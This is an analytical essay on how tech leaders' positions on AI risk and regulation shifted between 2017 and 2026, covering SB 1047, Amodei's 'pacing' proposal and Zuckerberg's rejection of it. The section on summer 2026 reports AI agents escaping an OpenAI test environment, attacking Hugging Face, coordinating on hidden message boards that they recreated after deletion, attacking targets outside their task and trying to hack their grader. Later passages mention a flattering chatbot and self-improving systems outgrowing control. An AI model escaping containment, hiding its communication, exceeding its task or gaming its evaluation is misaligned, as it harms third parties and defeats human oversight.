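On 13 September 2023, Musk and Zuckerberg sat at opposite ends of a table at a closed meeting in the US Senate. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had invited them along with Altman, Gates, Nadella, Pichai, Huang and others. Schumer said afterwards that everyone raised a hand when he asked whether the government needed to regulate AI. Musk told reporters that the industry needed a referee, while Zuckerberg asked Congress to support both innovation and safeguards.

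Raising a hand, like endorsing the Asilomar principles, committed nobody to anything. In 2024, California's legislature gave the companies a specific bill to support or oppose. SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them over disasters such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage.

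Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed the bill. Meta published its models for anyone to use and alter, so it could not easily shut them down or control what others did with them. After the legislature made some of the changes Anthropic had asked for, the company concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. In August 2024 Musk said that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill. The governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it covered the largest models whether or not anyone used them for anything risky.

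Musk's support for SB 1047 is the best evidence that he meant what he told the governors in 2017, because the bill would have bound his own company, xAI. He was also suing OpenAI, which opposed the bill, but the bill would not have treated OpenAI any worse than xAI. Meta's position was consistent too, because its lobby group had been asking for caution about new laws since 2017.

### What had changed by the summer of 2026

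In 2018, a good example of an AI system with the wrong goal was a boat going round in circles in a video game. By August 2026, there was a much more serious example. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had coordinated the hacking on secret message boards, and when OpenAI found and deleted the boards, the agents made new ones, according to Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*.

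Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, adds that the agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. Some sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. They also tried to hack the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

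This incident is much closer than the boat to what Bostrom and Russell had predicted. The boat exploited a badly chosen score, but unlike the agents, it did nothing outside the game and did not resist correction. The incident also fits Brooks's forecast that people would meet less dangerous machines before very dangerous ones. Whether that is reassuring depends on how long people have to learn from the less dangerous ones.

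Amodei thought time might be short. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he pointed out that four years earlier AI could hardly produce a sensible line of code, and that it now wrote most of the software at the big AI companies. By September he believed that progress had sped up drastically since about the start of the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, which he called recursive self-improvement. Good's intelligence explosion would be an extreme case of it.

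People inside the companies had become worried too. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, but did not ask for the slowdown itself. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and, according to Platformer, Dawn Song, Meta's vice-president of AI research. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the industry's leaders of "gambling with our lives".

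### Twelve September

Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time on a Saturday, days after Coxon's resignation. He took the word "pacing" from the employees' statement, to which he linked, and defined it as giving companies enough time to make their models safe, without halting training or technical progress. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic promised to do this whatever others did.
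2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, chiefly China, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

The plan resembles Musk's 2017 proposal to the governors for an agency that would first study the developers and later slow all of them together. Amodei cited banking as his precedent, because some bank supervisors work inside the banks they watch, and did not cite Musk. The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, since anyone who thinks that companies race because each fears the others would probably propose a similar plan.

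Amodei had not supported a pause in 2023. He wrote that it had made little sense then because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, and he compared studying their dangers to learning human psychology from bacteria. This is close to Ng's argument about Mars, but Amodei thought that argument no longer applied in 2026. He believed the models of 2026 could teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Musk had signed up for a slowdown in 2023, when Amodei would have rejected it, but the two men agreed in 2026.

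Berkowitz recorded the responses. At 11 a.m. Musk quoted the essay on X and wrote, "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m. He also told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. At 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the details needed work "but the direction is correct".

Hassabis had told Metz in 2018 that people should use the calm years to prepare, and had thought Musk extreme. He now sided with Musk on a matter he considered urgent. He had already proposed a standards body for advanced AI, modelled on the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, and probably funded by the industry so that it could afford good engineers and enough computing. Nadella also welcomed "deliberate pacing" but objected to leaving it to a few companies. Huamani (2026) sets out these positions in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*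 and quotes Altman as saying that competitive pressure on America should not "justify recklessness".

Altman and Amodei had long worried publicly about AI. Altman called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom*, argues that whatever one thinks of the two men's business interests, they have a long record of concern. That makes it less likely that they invented the fear for the later debates. It doesn't explain why they had built the systems they feared, though both said that somebody else would have built them otherwise.

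Amodei admitted a gap in his plan. Democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects would overtake them. He hoped for a year or two. Zuckerberg had written in August that even a two-month advantage in AI was very valuable, which suggests that leads are usually short. If America's lead was only months, the first two steps could not provide most of the time Amodei wanted, and the plan depended almost entirely on the third. Altman had just called for a compact between Washington and Beijing, as Gonzalez (2026) reported in *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown*. But Berkowitz saw no sign of second thoughts in China, and on 14 September President Trump called the premise a "sick conspiracy".

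### Why Zuckerberg and Huang refused

In an interview published in July, Zuckerberg said that other laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and that the debate needed realism (Knapp, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI*). On 10 August, he predicted in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay on Meta's website, that people would be able to use superintelligence "in the next few years". He no longer treated danger from such machines as far-fetched, and he listed keeping human control over superintelligence among the concerns that Meta was working on.

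His solution was to give superintelligence to everybody. He argued that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases he ought to lose, but courts would be fairer than they are today if everyone had one. Similarly, no computer would be safe if only one person had a superintelligent hacker, but if everyone did, people would use theirs to find and fix security weaknesses. He expected many AI systems with different owners to check one another in the same way. Because people want different things, he thought no single superintelligence could be good to everyone, so the worst course was for a few laboratories to build powerful models and keep them to themselves.

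Musk and Altman had said much the same when they founded OpenAI. There is no evidence that Zuckerberg took the idea from them. Meta had its own reasons to favor the idea, since the company gives models away and its other products depend on reaching billions of people.

The old objection still applies: spreading AI widely doesn't help if the systems themselves are out of control. The agents at OpenAI worked together against everybody else instead of checking one another. Zuckerberg could answer that they all came from one company, and that he wants rival systems from several. He also pointed out that Hugging Face had used openly available models to deal with security incidents. That is a fair point about defending computers, where people can fix a weakness once they find it, but it is less convincing about an engineered disease. Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at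 Anthropic, objected that Zuckerberg never explained how he would handle a harm that people can't recover from and learn from.

Zuckerberg described the greatest weakness in his plan. He wrote that a system that improved itself might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same amount of electricity, and could then outweigh everyone else combined. At 100 times, a system with about 1 per cent of the world's computing would equal all the rest (if its share is *s*, then 100*s* = 1 − *s*, so *s* = 1/101).

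He answered that Meta and others would devote the "significant majority" of their computing to people's own goals. That majority would not be enough if, for example, Meta gave 80 units of computing to its customers' agents and 20 to a self-improving system that became 100 times as efficient. The system would then have the equivalent of 2,000 units against the customers' 80. The balance survives only if each improvement reaches the customers' agents almost as soon as the system discovers it, or if people keep the system under control, which is the original control problem.

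He also argued that if billions of people come to trust their agents, developers must have solved alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend. But people can trust an agent that isn't trustworthy. Many users, for example, had liked the version of ChatGPT that flattered them.

On 15 September, three days after Amodei's essay, Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown. He didn't name Anthropic or any other company, as ABC News noted in *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), and he hadn't named Musk in 2017 either. Zuckerberg (2026) wrote that every laboratory already had "the responsibility and incentive" to go only as fast as it safely could, because people won't use agents that don't do what they ask and companies are liable for the harm their models cause. He argued that any laboratory that neglected alignment would fall behind. He said Meta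 had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safer, and added, "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would."

Jensen Huang made the same case on stage in San Francisco that day, a few hours after Amodei spoke at the same event. He said a company that finds its product unsafe should stop and fix it, but otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can". He saw no need for new laws. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, placed the two men on the same side.

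The delay of Muse is evidence for them. Meta chose to wait several months, a considerable sacrifice given how highly Zuckerberg valued even a two-month lead. But customers can punish only the failures that affect them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a test inside OpenAI. The victim was not the customer, and nobody could yet refuse to buy the product. Liability law covers more failures, because a victim can sue. It works badly for the largest disasters, since a company can't pay for more damage than it is worth. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

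### Who would gain from a slowdown?

David Sacks, a technology investor who had worked for Trump, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it would show that the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or a trick for the coming elections.

The charge fits 2026 better than 2017, because a leading company can gain from rules that keep competitors in their present order. In 2017, the person asking for a regulator was funding a small laboratory that trailed Google. In 2026, Anthropic was ahead. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that it was about to sell shares to the public and had made a profit for two quarters in a row. Amodei wrote that a coordinated plan would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf agreed with him that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous,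 but thought that Amodei was the wrong person to set the pace and that the industry should not police itself.

Sacks's test was not quite fair, because Amodei's whole argument was that a company can't slow down much by itself. Amodei had also made one unconditional promise, to let independent evaluators into Anthropic, where they would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to Huamani. Grech quotes Altman as promising the same for OpenAI within hours of the essay. Evaluators with that access could tell outsiders whether the companies were keeping their word, but their presence alone would not slow the companies down.

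Business interests again only partly predict people's positions. Huang's company sells the processors that AI developers buy, so a slowdown might cost it a great deal. A company that has fallen behind should welcome limits on the leaders, which would explain Musk's support for a slowdown. But Zuckerberg opposed it, even though Meta was also behind. Meta wanted legal protection for training its models on the output of other companies' models, which is most useful to a company with something to learn from them.

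Musk's conduct is the hardest to reconcile with his words. In August he told the staff of Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX had bought for $60 billion, that AI would inevitably become impossible to control and that his company therefore had to build it before others did. In *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, which relies on a report in The Information, Landymore (2026) asked why it would matter who came first if nobody could control the result. One possible answer is that the builder might still shape the machine's values. Altman had given Musk a version of the argument for building AI first in 2015, but he included proposals for keeping the technology safe, which Musk does not seem to have done at Cursor.

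Three days after Musk endorsed Amodei's essay, *Elon Musk, the world’s richest man, says he’s living in an Airstream* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that he was living in a trailer beside xAI's data centre in Memphis to oversee its biggest expansion yet. Late that month, he planned to switch on another 660,000 Nvidia processors in three batches by the end of the year. In 2017, OpenAI's leaders had thought 5,000 would be enough for their next step. Musk expected xAI to match Anthropic's and OpenAI's models within two or three months and perhaps to lead in about six, according to *上线66万英伟达Blackwell GPU* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. xAI also rented spare computing to its rivals Google and Anthropic in deals worth billions of dollars, according to *马斯克又睡工地了* (凤凰网, 2026).

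Musk's warning may still have been sincere. He had told the governors that a company that slows down alone gets crushed, and someone who believes that can, without contradiction, ask for a limit on all companies and go as fast as possible until there is one. But Amodei believed it too, and he still offered something before the others had agreed, while Musk offered three words.

### The two men's statements, 2017 and 2026

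| Question | 2016–2017 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Zuckerberg:** Could AI endanger humanity? | The fear is "far-fetched", and doomsday talk is irresponsible | Keeping control of superintelligence is a real concern, but rivals talk too much of doom | Dropped the dismissal, kept the complaint |
| **Zuckerberg:** What will AI be able to do? | Make driving safer and diagnose illness | Exceed human ability within a few years | Far more ambitious |
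| **Zuckerberg:** What will keep it safe? | Machines serve people by default | Customers, liability and rival AIs | A new argument for the same confidence |
| **Zuckerberg:** What is wrong with delay? | People die who could have lived | Even a month could cost America its lead | Kept, with another main reason |
| **Musk:** Could AI endanger humanity? | It is a "fundamental risk" to civilisation | People will inevitably lose control of it | Kept, and more fatalistic |
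| **Musk:** Who should check the developers? | A public agency | Competitors, who would test one another's models | Largely dropped the agency |
| **Musk:** Should development slow down? | Yes, if a regulator slows everyone | Yes: "Dario is right" | Kept |
| **Musk:** What is he building? | OpenAI, with about 55 staff | One of the world's largest AI data centres | Much more to lose |

Zuckerberg remained optimistic about AI even after he changed his mind about how close superintelligence was. In 2017 he could say that Musk was worrying about machines that nobody was building. By 2025 he was building them himself, and wrote in a note that VentureBeat printed that Meta had seen its systems begin to improve themselves and that superintelligence was "now in sight". He did not have to reconsider his optimism, because it had always relied more on the idea that AI would serve people than on the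 danger being distant, but he did need a new account of why AI would serve them.

He also now describes the harm of delay differently. In 2017 he was defending the use of AI in cars and medicine. In 2026 he still expected AI to cure diseases, and thought science should speed up, but he gave more attention to China. He wrote that falling behind China would almost certainly be a larger problem for national security than any particular danger AI might bring. He did not estimate the size of either, just as he had not estimated how many deaths delay would cause.

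Zuckerberg conceded more to regulation than his post of 15 September suggests. In the August essay he proposed that companies give the government unfinished versions of new models, so that officials could strengthen important computer systems before the models were released. He also gave Meta's independent directors the power to approve its safety criteria, because he didn't think one person should decide how to release superintelligence. He was now offering governments some of the insight that Musk had wanted them to have in 2017, while still resisting rules that would slow releases.

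Musk moved in the other direction. In an interview with The Economist in the summer of 2026, he doubted that an official without deep technical knowledge could judge whether a model was safe to release. He suggested that competitors review each new model for a week or two, since they have the knowledge and a motive to find faults. Huamani quotes him as saying that they would "keep the others honest". The idea is sensible for finding faults, but competitors also have a motive to exaggerate them, and they may agree to overlook a danger they all share. In 2017, Musk had thought that companies could not restrain themselves. He didn't explain why they now could, and he endorsed an essay that called for government regulation, so it is unclear whether he had given up on an agency.

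Neither Musk nor Zuckerberg had persuaded the other. The Future of Life Institute, which had hosted Musk on stage at Asilomar, was still arguing against Zuckerberg. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthony Aguirre, the institute's head, responded to the August essay by saying that Meta had chosen "human replacement and disempowerment" and calling on governments to bring about a pause. This went further than what Musk, Altman or Amodei were asking for.

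### Measuring capability

A coordinated slowdown needs some way to tell how capable each company's AI is. According to Huamani, OpenAI had published a plan that addressed this days before Amodei's essay. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the company would press for compatible international ways of measuring capabilities and deciding when development should slow or stop, even if this slowed the progress of its own models. He also wanted federal rules to include common tests, incident reporting and shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement.

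Such measures would provide some of the tools that Pachocki, Kaplan and the other employees had said in July were missing. OpenAI's old promise to stop competing had left the company to judge for itself how close a rival was to AGI. With a common measure, outsiders could make that judgment, and a limit could apply to every company, whichever was ahead.

A limit tied to a measure could still go wrong, because a company could try to keep its score down while its models went on improving. Like OpenAI's boat, the company would have every reason to attend to the score and ignore its purpose.
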